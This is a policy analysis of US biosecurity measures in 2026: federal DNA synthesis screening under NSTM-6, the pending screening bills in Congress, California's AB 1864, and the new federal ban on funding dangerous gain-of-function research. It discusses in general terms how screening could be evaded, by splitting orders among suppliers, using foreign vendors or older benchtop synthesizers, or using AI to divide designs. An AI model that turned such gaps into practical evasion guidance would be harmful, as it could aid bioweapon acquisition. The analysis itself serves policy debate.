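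The university must buy from an Adherent Supplier. The supplier verifies the customer and runs the sequence through its verified screener, which finds no match. Nobody has anything to report, so the supplier ships the gene and keeps a record of the order until at least November 2035. The scientist may notice only that she has fewer suppliers to choose from. But if she had bought the same gene from a cheaper, uncertified supplier, she would have broken the rule even though the gene is harmless, and the university could have faced penalties.

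The company can buy from anyone. If it picks the same certified supplier, its order may well go through the same checks, since running separate systems for federally funded customers and everyone else could be awkward. But NTI points out that nothing requires this. The duty to screen "every order" therefore seems to cover only purchases that fall under the policy.

If the company instead picks a supplier without certification, NSTM-6 imposes no duties on either of them. The supplier doesn't have to check the sequence or the customer, keep a record or report anything, though it may do so voluntarily, as members of the industry consortium do. This makes no difference to safety when the gene is harmless, but NSTM-6 would also impose no duties if the company had ordered a sequence of concern.

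The company's position would change if it took federal life-sciences money, even as a junior partner on someone else's grant. The university may have good reason to apply the rule to all its laboratories. Under the 2024 framework, Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the purchasing rule to all life-sciences research, "regardless of funding source", and to work abroad that the university supported. A single rule saves staff from working out which grant paid for each tube of DNA. NSTM-6 strengthens the incentive to cover every laboratory, because one researcher's mistake can put the whole institution's funding at risk.

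### Criticisms and replies

The policy received "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, thinks the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also welcomes the policy and expects it to make DNA harder to misuse. But both have reservations, as does Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins.

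Esvelt's main worry is that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which could happen at companies that sell to both universities and private buyers. The White House also wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI calls this an aspiration with no enforcement.

Certification could make suppliers that don't screen easier to find. Federally funded scientists need to know which suppliers are certified, and if the government publishes a list, anyone can see who isn't on it. Monrad and colleagues want bad actors to remain unsure which suppliers screen, and a public list would reduce that uncertainty. Only a rule for all suppliers would fix this within the United States, and the bills now before Congress are meant to create one.

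Gronvall adds that the policy applies only within the United States. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a buyer could order from a country with looser rules. Some foreign suppliers may seek certification so they can sell to federally funded researchers.

**Short orders from several suppliers.** Esvelt also points out that someone could stay below the 50-nucleotide limit by splitting a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Gammack is concerned that AI could help people divide a design into parts that each look harmless. One reply is that the limit is already down from the original 200 nucleotides, and that lowering it further would produce more false matches.

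That explains why the limit isn't lower, but the problem remains. A better answer would be to examine orders placed with different suppliers together. Direct reports from screeners to the FBI partly do this, but they cover only flagged orders, and the purpose of dividing a sequence is to avoid a flag. The information-sharing system in the AI Action Plan might help more if it let suppliers notice that the same customer was placing unusual orders elsewhere. But it would require competing companies to share details about their customers, some of whose work is commercially secret.

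The new rule for benchtop synthesizers applies to new machines, but Gronvall notes that laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. The number of unprotected machines should fall as laboratories replace them. However, the owners most likely to accept a voluntary trade-in are probably those who pose the least risk, and an active second-hand market could keep old machines in use for years.

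Gronvall's broader objection is that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic copy, so even perfect screening would leave other routes to engineered organisms open. Few supporters of screening would dispute this. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one of many tools, and she wants more money for vaccine development, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in a pandemic of any origin. Her objection is therefore mostly about priorities. It would count against NSTM-6 itself only if spending on screening took money away from those measures, and suppliers and their customers bear much of the cost of screening.

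**NIST's funding.** Nearly everything new in the policy depends on NIST. Before October 2027, it has to write standards, build and maintain the list, verify screeners, test suppliers and set conditions for offline machines. Endy warns that this is a lot of work in a short time and that the money may not arrive. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

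H.R. 3029, as introduced in Congress, would authorise $5 million a year for related work at NIST from 2026 to 2030. The bill would take this from money already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate the funds before NIST could spend them.

This is perhaps the most serious practical criticism, because a delay at NIST would hold up everyone else. Suppliers can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and scientists can't buy from certified suppliers until some exist. If only a few suppliers qualify by October 2027, the government will have to either postpone the rule or make laboratories compete for them. The recent record isn't encouraging. The policy itself arrived 15 months late, and the guidance for the framework's October deadline was still missing 11 days before it.

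**Work for biosafety staff.** Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers, who oversee laboratory safety at universities and other institutions. They may have to train scientists, check purchases and answer suppliers' questions about flagged orders. Some of this work isn't new, because universities already had to verify suppliers' attestations under the 2024 framework. Checking a name against an official list should take less time than reading each supplier's attestation.

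The heavier penalties, however, could make legitimate orders harder. If one careless purchase can endanger a whole university's grants, administrators may require approval for every order, including those for harmless genes. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers. A well-funded university will find that easier to provide than a small college with one part-time biosafety officer. NIST could reduce the burden by keeping false matches rare, since each one can lead to questions and paperwork.

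A later president can quickly revise or withdraw NSTM-6 without Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and ordered the replacement of the 2024 framework less than four months later. A supplier deciding whether to invest in better screening has to consider that the rule might change again before the investment pays off.

On the other hand, the administration that replaced the framework adopted a stricter policy, which suggests that screening has support in both parties. The harm came mainly from the 18 months of uncertainty in between. Executive policy also has an advantage over a statute because officials can update it without waiting for Congress. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock and the need to keep rules adaptable among the main challenges for screening policy. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, but that is a long time in AI,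 so how well the policy works will depend largely on whether NIST updates its list and tests more often.

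## Bills to make DNA screening compulsory for all suppliers

Congress could require every supplier to screen its orders, whoever the customers are. In 2026, members introduced two bills with this aim, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Both were still in committee in mid-November. By then, California had passed its own screening law.

### What the Senate bill would require

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to write binding rules with the head of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The bill sets out who must comply and what the rules must contain, but it leaves most technical details to the department, including the shortest sequence that suppliers must check.

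The duties fall on "covered providers", who include anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells synthesis equipment there, such as benchtop synthesizers. They apply wherever the supplier is based and whether or not the customer has federal funding. But the definition mentions resellers only of equipment, so it may not cover a company that buys finished DNA and resells it. It also doesn't seem to cover a US supplier's sales to customers abroad.

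Suppliers would have to screen for every sequence on a national list of sequences of concern. The Secretary would draw up the list with advice from other agencies, industry and academic researchers, and members of the public could recommend additions. A faster procedure would allow provisional additions, perhaps aided by software that scans new scientific papers. The screening rules would have to prioritize sequences that could create pathogens with pandemic potential.

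The bill also addresses Esvelt's worry that a buyer could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Each supplier would need a way to send information about orders for potential sequences of concern to a shared system, which would look for related pieces across companies. How well this works would depend on what Commerce counts as a potential sequence of concern. If suppliers sent only the orders their own software had flagged, the shared system would still miss pieces that look harmless.

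Suppliers would also have to verify each customer's identity and check that they have a legitimate purpose. Commerce would have to exempt clearly harmless sequences and products from this customer check. For example, a company ordering the gene for green fluorescent protein might not have to prove its identity or purpose, but the supplier would presumably still check the sequence to confirm that the exemption applied. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record.

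### Audits and penalties

Commerce would have to set up a conformity assessment system, with audits of how suppliers had screened their orders and customers. Auditors would run adversarial tests at random intervals. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and order a disguised piece of a listed sequence. If the supplier shipped it, the supplier would get a grace period to show that it had fixed the problem, and could lose its conformity status if it did not.

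The Attorney General could then sue. A court could order the supplier to stop the violation or to pay up to $500,000 if it is an individual and up to $750,000 if it is an organisation. These limits would rise with inflation and would also apply to suppliers that gave false or misleading information. A supplier that lost its conformity status could apparently keep selling to private customers until a court stopped it.

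The bill would require anyone who receives federal funds to buy from a supplier that meets the screening rules. This is broader than the NSTM-6 condition, which covers only recipients of life-sciences funding. Read literally, the requirement could apply to a company whose federal money has nothing to do with biology. But the bill's penalties cover only breaches of the screening and customer-check rules, so a buyer who used a non-compliant supplier would not face a fine under the bill.

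The bill's clause on lawsuits refers to a grace period in a paragraph that does not exist, an error that a committee could easily correct. The bill also does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records or report suspicious orders to law enforcement, both of which NSTM-6 requires. Commerce might include these duties in its screening rules, but a supplier could challenge a duty that Congress had not clearly authorised.

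### A testing ground and a review of federal powers

The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a wider biosecurity strategy. Two other parts of the bill are meant to help with that strategy.

NIST would have a year to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", a controlled setting where companies, researchers and officials could try out new biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them. Before Commerce required anyone to use new screening software, for example, they might test whether it catches more hazards without delaying too many ordinary orders. NIST would report every year on whether the tests had produced any promising approaches.

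The director of OSTP, the White House science office, would have 90 days to review which agencies have powers over biosecurity and biosafety, identify gaps and overlaps, and plan improvements. Within another 90 days, the director would have to report to Congress and start carrying out the plan. The report would cover which powers the government could combine and whether that would require a new agency. Since the administration would have to act within existing law, any new powers would need another act of Congress.

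The review has to consider how Commerce's new screening rules fit with those of other agencies, but it is due nine months before Commerce's deadline for writing its rules.

### The House bill and earlier attempts

Members of the House introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, seven months after the Senate bill. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as bipartisan and gives its purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The title's mention of foreign commerce could mean that the bill covers exports more widely than S. 3741 does, or it could simply invoke Congress's constitutional power over trade, as the phrase often does.

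According to NTI, each bill has strengths, and the sponsors should merge them. The version that NTI wants would share S. 3741's one-year deadline for Commerce and its requirement to review the rules at least every two years. It would go further than S. 3741 in three ways:

- It would cover all resellers, including those that sell DNA.
- It would apply to sales to foreign customers as well as American ones.
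- It would authorise NIST to verify screening software and test it against AI-designed sequences.

S. 3741 would have NIST evaluate screening methods. The bill does not mention AI, but 69 AI and national-security leaders called for screening legislation in an open letter that NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, publicised in June.

Congress has considered compulsory screening before. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, describes the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill from two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo. The bill, which never passed, would have had the health department write the rules instead of Commerce.

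A bill that imposes no duties on suppliers has got further. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (H.R. 3029) in April 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would support NIST's research and standards for screening, and bring together companies, academics and non-profit groups to agree on best practices. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the version that reached the Senate would start the funding of $5 million a year in 2027, a year later than first proposed.

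The House passed H.R. 3029 in July 2026 under a procedure that suspends its normal rules (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). The procedure limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, so House leaders mostly use it for bills that few members oppose. The vote is good evidence that members of both parties want better screening standards, but much weaker evidence that they would vote to make companies follow them.

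### Why careful suppliers want a law

Supporters of compulsory screening argue that a voluntary system penalises companies that screen. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, writes that screening costs money and slows some orders, and that a company that skips it may win the sale.

In an invented example, two suppliers each sell 10,000 genes a year for $100 apiece, and each gene costs $90 to make. One screens every order, which adds an average of $4 for software and staff time, and the other doesn't screen.

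| | Supplier that screens | Supplier that doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gene | $94 | $90 |
| Profit per gene at a price of $100 | $6 | $10 |
| Profit per gene at a price of $93 | Loss of $1 | $3 |

If the second supplier cuts its price to $93, it still makes money. The first supplier would lose $1 on every gene if it matched that price, so it can lose customers, lose money or stop screening. It may also lose customers who are in a hurry, because it holds some orders for review. If a law required both to screen, each gene would cost either supplier $94, and neither could make a profit at $93. They would have to compete on something else, such as quality or cheaper manufacturing.

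This works only if the government enforces the law. The second supplier would save $40,000 a year by breaking it. If S. 3741's maximum penalty of $750,000 were the only risk, cheating would be profitable on average if the yearly chance of a full penalty was below about 5% (40,000 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 0.053). Random tests could probably raise the chance above that.

A much larger supplier that sold a million genes a year would save $4 million by not screening, more than five times the maximum penalty. The bill doesn't make clear whether each unscreened order would count as a separate violation. If it wouldn't, the risk of a court order or of losing federally funded customers would deter a large company more than the fine.

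Some evidence suggests that real suppliers face this problem. According to NTI, the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a summary of the Senate bill by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, who calls the vast majority of DNA synthesis companies "good actors" but adds that some are not. This evidence does not show how many sales careful firms lose, and the number may be small if most customers prefer suppliers they trust.

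The companies making this argument also stand to gain from the law. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters, along with Aclid, which sells screening software. Compulsory screening would raise costs for competitors of the first three companies and bring Aclid more customers.

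That doesn't make the argument wrong, because the law is meant to remove the advantage of firms that don't screen. But it makes the way Commerce writes the details important to watch. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its advantage, among the risks for screening policy. Large suppliers could, for example, press for expensive procedures that they already have in place and smaller competitors can't afford.

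### Costs and confidentiality

Small suppliers would probably find compulsory screening harder to afford than large ones, because some costs don't depend on the number of orders. If software and audits cost $50,000 a year, a company that sells 5,000 genes a year would pay $10 a gene, while one that sells 500,000 would pay 10 cents. Researchers would pay some of these costs through higher prices, and they might have fewer suppliers to choose from if small ones closed.

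The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) replies that many leading US biotechnology firms already meet the standards in S. 3741. This suggests the rules are practical, but leading firms are best able to pay for screening. The bill's exemption for harmless products and its promise of technical help, including with orders that give ambiguous results, are more relevant to small suppliers. However, the bill offers these suppliers no money. It also authorises none for Commerce or NIST, so both would have to rely on existing budgets or persuade Congress to provide more.

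A new company or an independent scientist might not qualify for the faster reviews as easily as a university with a long record of safe purchases. Carter and Butchello raised a similar concern about checks on the users of biological AI tools. The bill does not limit faster reviews to universities, so Commerce could reduce the problem by letting newer customers build up a record of legitimate orders.

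Confidentiality matters most to companies whose orders could reveal a new drug or an engineered crop before they have patented it. A shared system for detecting split orders would hold information from many competitors and be an obvious target for hackers. S. 3741 therefore requires that suppliers be able to submit information in a way that preserves privacy. SecureDNA's screening system suggests this is technically possible, although detecting pieces of a sequence ordered from different suppliers is harder.

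The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill also applies this exemption to customer information in these submissions, but only "if applicable", so it might not protect an academic scientist whose order has no commercial value. The exemption also doesn't address leaks or limit what officials may do with the information. Commerce would have to decide who could see the data, for what purpose and for how long.

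### The power to expand the list

Fleetwood (2026) objects more broadly to the government's power to decide which sequences are dangerous. *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* argues that in a bird flu pandemic, federal officials would have authority over both the genetic sequences needed to build the virus and those needed to make countermeasures.

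Listing a sequence under S. 3741 would require suppliers to look more closely at an order for it and at the person who placed the order, but the bill doesn't ban the sale of any sequence. Vaccine developers could still buy parts of a listed virus, as they do now from suppliers that screen voluntarily.

Still, the bill sets few limits on adding sequences. It doesn't say how long a provisional listing may last or how a scientist could contest one. During an outbreak, officials would have good reason to list the new pathogen quickly, but laboratories across the country would be ordering pieces of it at the same time to develop tests and vaccines. Delaying each order by even a few days could do real harm. A time limit on provisional listings and automatic fast review for known public-health laboratories would address most of this problem and still let officials act quickly.

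If the published list named particular sequences, attackers might learn from it which ones are worth trying to make, or which variations suppliers don't check. The bill requires strong data security and confidentiality for the system that updates the list, but outside scientists need to see enough of the list to notice mistakes.

### Foreign suppliers and new technology

S. 3741 would apply to anyone who sells DNA to people in the United States, including foreign suppliers. It would be harder to enforce against suppliers abroad, because a company without US offices or assets could ignore a US court, and the bill gives customs officers no new power to stop its packages. An attacker abroad could avoid the law by ordering from a supplier outside the United States.

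The best reply is Hopkins's point that access to the US market gives large exporters a strong reason to comply. That incentive is weak for a small supplier with few American customers. Congress could also extend the law to exports, as NTI recommends, so that at least American suppliers would not sell unscreened DNA abroad.

A statute can also become outdated faster than Congress can amend it, particularly as AI produces designs that existing screening software may miss. S. 3741 deals with this by putting very little technical detail in the law itself. Commerce could change the list at any time and would have to review the rules at least every two years, compared with at least every four under NSTM-6. NIST would also study software that predicts what a sequence does and so might catch hazards that don't resemble known ones.

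This leaves a lot to the officials in charge. The bill sets deadlines but provides no penalty if Commerce misses them, and NSTM-6 came out late. Regular tests with newly designed sequences would probably do more to keep screening up to date than a formal review of the rules.

### California's law and the argument over state rules

California legislators passed a bill to regulate suppliers in 2021, several years before the current bills in Congress. It would have required suppliers and equipment makers to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or have the state health department verify that their screening was at least as strong as the consortium's (LegiScan, *Gene synthesis providers*, 2021). The governor vetoed it that October (BillTrack50, *CA AB70*, 2021).

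The second attempt, Assembly Bill 1864 from Assembly member Marc Berman, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA and makers of benchtop synthesizers may not produce these products in California, or sell or deliver them to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal screening framework. They must also publish a statement that they follow it. Non-urgent state laws generally take effect at the start of the following year, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, so this one would apply from 1 January 2027.

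| | S. 3741 | California's AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in mid-November 2026 | In a Senate committee | Law |
| Sales covered | To people in the United States | To customers in California, and anything made in the state |
| Standard | New rules from the Commerce Department | Federal framework as revised in September 2024 |
| How a supplier shows compliance | Audits and random tests | Its own public statement |
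| Changes to the standard | Review at least every two years | Needs a new state law |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for others | $5,000 for each day of violation |

The California penalty grows over time, reaching $750,000 after 150 days. That is the most a company would owe under the federal bill, unless a court counted several violations. But California relies on the same kind of self-attestation that the federal government has just decided to replace, so officials may struggle to discover when a supplier isn't screening properly.

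AB 1864 ties suppliers to the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the bill became law. An earlier draft described the 2024 text as the "sole operative version", according to an analysis in the California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026). Tying the law to one version prevents the White House from weakening it by changing federal policy, but it also means that California suppliers won't automatically have to adopt stricter federal standards.

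The old framework's definition of a sequence of concern became broader in October 2026, but the promised federal guidance on it had still not appeared early that month. California may now have to explain the definition itself, since the federal government has abandoned the framework.

Gammack credits California for acting but would prefer one national rule. He argues that different state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, since a buyer can have DNA delivered in another state. More states may follow California. New York's Assembly passed a bill on gene synthesis in March 2026 and sent it to the state Senate, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2026). A supplier with customers in both states could eventually have to meet two sets of rules as well as the federal purchasing policy.

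The case for state laws is that they can take effect while Congress is still deciding. California is also a large market, and many suppliers may find it easier to screen all their orders than to separate out the ones from California. State laws with similar requirements would not create much extra work for suppliers, but differences in their lists, minimum sequence lengths or reporting rules would make compliance harder.

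S. 3741 would replace earlier voluntary federal guidance, but its current text has no clause about state law, so passing it would not end this argument. Courts could still set aside a state rule that directly conflicted with the federal one. A supplier that could obey both rules would probably have to, even if that meant publishing a statement about the 2024 framework after meeting Commerce's newer standards. If Congress wants a single national rule, it will need to say so in the law and decide whether states may set stricter requirements.

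### Where the bills stand as Congress ends

S. 3741 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. At the end of April, the American Institute of Physics page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed one co-sponsor and no action since the bill's introduction. The same committee has had H.R. 3029, the standards bill, since July, so it could combine the two bills.

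In the House, H.R. 10197 is with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which oversees much of the regulation of business, while H.R. 3029 came through the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST. A merged bill could therefore need the agreement of both committees. Energy and Commerce has shown some interest in the subject, and one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI and biosecurity in December 2025, according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

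Legis1 (2026) reported in September that members of the House biotechnology caucus considered AI-enabled gene synthesis a priority but would not push new legislation before the end of the year. On 12 November NTI was asking for a merged bill early in the next Congress, which suggests that even a leading supporter did not expect one in the current Congress.

The bills have very little time to pass in December 2026. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. H.R. 3029, which the House has already approved, will lapse unless the Senate also passes it. Supporters can introduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it will get a new number and have to go through committees and votes again. Members who supported it may also have left or moved to other committees.

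Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) records that an earlier version of the standards bill, H.R. 9194, cleared the House science committee in September 2024. That version lapsed when the Congress ended. Salinas and McCormick introduced H.R. 3029 in April 2025, and the House passed it 15 months later. The bill is modest and few members seem to oppose it, so a compulsory rule could well take longer.

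Even if Congress passed a merged bill as early as March 2027 and kept the one-year deadline, Commerce would have until March 2028 to write the rules, and suppliers would probably need more time to adapt. Until then, a US supplier with no federally funded customers and no business in California could still legally sell DNA without screening it.

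## The US policy on high-risk biological research

Rules on research funding can apply earlier than DNA screening, when a scientist asks for money to do an experiment. The main US rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Projects that might do so need an independent review first. The ban mostly doesn't apply to in silico research, which is done entirely on computers, even when scientists use AI to design new biological agents.

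### From lists of pathogens to outcomes

Earlier US rules grew out of the idea of dual use research, which is beneficial research whose results someone could misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the idea to a 2004 National Research Council report. The idea drew little attention until scientists wrote papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily. The government issued oversight policies in 2012 and 2014, and in October 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The government issued guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, and a 2024 policy combined the oversight of dual use research and research on these pathogens.

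The new policy replaces all of these. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement. Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, dropped its version of the 2024 policy (NIH's *Implementation Update*). In June, NIH also suspended or ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to a notice the University of Maine forwarded to its researchers. Some laboratories had therefore waited more than a year for the new policy.

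The older rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The new policy can apply to any biological agent. It covers research that could:

- make the agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or vaccines against it
- help it resist treatment or avoid detection
- help it survive or spread
- change which species or tissues it can infect
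- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreate an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of agricultural trade.

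An outcome test suits AI-designed agents better than a list does, because a new design wouldn't be on the list. But the test is harder to apply, because a scientist has to predict the result of an experiment before doing it, not just know which agents she is working with.

### What the government won't fund

The policy also restricts research abroad, which gives four categories in all.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
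|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes | Allowed if an independent review finds that it isn't in the prohibited category |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
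| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The first two categories differ mostly in probability. An outcome is "potential" if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". If experts estimated a 3% chance of producing a more transmissible virus, one committee might call that substantial and another only non-trivial, and the project's funding would depend on that judgment. A law firm writing on Mondaq advises institutions to develop defensible procedures for distinguishing the two.

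### How a proposal goes through review

Before applying for federal life-sciences funding, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must state in writing whether the project falls into either gain-of-function category. If she thinks it may, she and her institution's review committee weigh the risks and benefits before she applies. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise. Some institutions already had such a committee under the earlier policies, including University of North Texas Health, whose *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) makes the review committee part of the biosafety committee. A designated official at the institution must also certify that each application is accurate.

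The funding agency then checks the investigator's statement and looks for risks she has missed. If it is considering funding a potential gain-of-function project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that they involve no prohibited research. It may also include cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and notice to journals before the scientists submit a paper.

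The agency sends these documents to a single review body for the whole government, with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days. Agencies can request a 30-day review when a project is critical to national security or to responding to a declared emergency, but a faster review doesn't lift the ban.

Once funding arrives, the institution's committee must check at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan. If the work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The work could turn into such research by accident, for example if a change meant to weaken a virus makes it spread better.

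A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose the grant and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years, and the institution can face the same penalties. As with the DNA purchasing policy, a false statement can also lead to a False Claims Act lawsuit. In September 2026 the Justice Department limited its use of agency guidance in such cases, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises Justice Manual To Limit Reliance On Agency Guidance*. The change probably won't protect someone who breaks the written terms of a grant, but it could make it harder to sue someone for not following an agency's explanation of those terms.

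The system depends heavily on the investigator's initial statement of whether a project is covered. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project isn't covered, so a false one has at least a 75% chance of avoiding a random audit. The agency's own check could also catch it, but a reviewer who has only the proposal may struggle to spot a risk the applicant left out.

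### A project that starts on a computer

The U.S. Government policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a covered agent, even if the design came from a computer. Purely computational work, including building models and designing "novel forms of biological agents", isn't prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

Suppose a university team wants to know how a respiratory virus might evolve to escape current vaccines, so that manufacturers can prepare better ones.

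| What the team does | Oversight under the policy |
|---|---|
| Applies for a federal grant to predict, with an AI model, which changes would help the virus escape | The investigator states in writing that the project isn't covered; nobody has to review the designs |
| Publishes the predictions | Only the institution's general duty not to release information that compromises national security or research safety |
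| Applies for a second grant to make some of the altered viruses | **Risk review begins**, with the committee, the agency and then the review body |
| Agrees to test isolated viral proteins, which can't infect anyone, instead of whole viruses | The review body considers whether this change keeps the work out of the prohibited category |
| Does the experiments | Yearly checks, and an immediate stop if a prohibited result seems possible |

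The predictions may have been public for a year by the time anyone reviews the risks. If the team had included both stages in one application, the review would have come before the design work, because the application would have included plans to modify the virus. Splitting a project in two can therefore delay the review, whether or not the scientists intend to avoid it.

The rules also depend on who pays for the laboratory stage. If a private foundation funded it at the same university, the ban wouldn't apply, but the university would have to report the work to its main federal funder each year. A company with no federal money would only be strongly encouraged to set up similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so could count against it if it later applied for federal funds or contracts.

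### Should review start with the design?

People who would leave computational work unregulated can point out that most designs are still far from a threat. Researchers recently used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Only 16 of the 285 they built (5.6%) worked, according to Wain-Hobson in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*. The laboratory work that follows design gives further chances to reduce the risk, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes.

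A rule on computation would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can check a laboratory's staff, equipment and deliveries, but a scientist can run many biological models on an ordinary server and leave little for anyone to see. Vaccine developers use the same methods, so a broad rule could delay a lot of useful work. *Virologist Opinions*, which draws on interviews with virologists, warns that poorly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without meaningfully reducing the risk.

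The case for earlier review is that computers are starting to replace some of the experiments that the policy regulates. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of host range, meaning which species a virus can infect. Scientists once needed animal experiments to learn how mutations affected host range, but biological AI models can increasingly predict these effects. A researcher could then produce much of the sensitive knowledge without doing an experiment that needs approval. Review at the experiment stage can also come too late, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous design from circulation once it is published.

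The 2024 policy included recommendations on computational risks, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. The new policy replaces them with a directive for OSTP to convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this group a new oversight body. That may overstate its role, because the policy sets no deadline for the group to meet or report and gives it no power to delay a project.

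Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, in their 2026 *Nature* article "Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI", propose that policies on dual-use research reflect new risks from technologies including AI and acknowledge the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A government could do both without banning any computation. For example, it could ask scientists to declare when a computational project aims for one of the seven outcomes, and review only those projects before the scientists publish specific designs. This wouldn't stop anyone who works in secret, but it would close the gap in the example above, where a well-meaning team publishes first and goes through review later.

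### Too broad or too weak

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, praises the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for Biosafety Now, likes the responsibility the policy places on investigators, since they understand their experiments better than any official. He also supports reviewing borderline projects individually, because no list could cover everything biologists might try.

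Many researchers find the definitions too broad. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says that shutting down research in these categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

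ASM also calls the line between dangerous and potential gain-of-function research ambiguous. Wain-Hobson disagrees, but the policy's text supports ASM. Investigators must halt funded work that has "the potential to meet" the definition of potential dangerous research, which makes the threshold doubly uncertain. The policy also states that a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow potential gain-of-function research, but its table allows that research after review.

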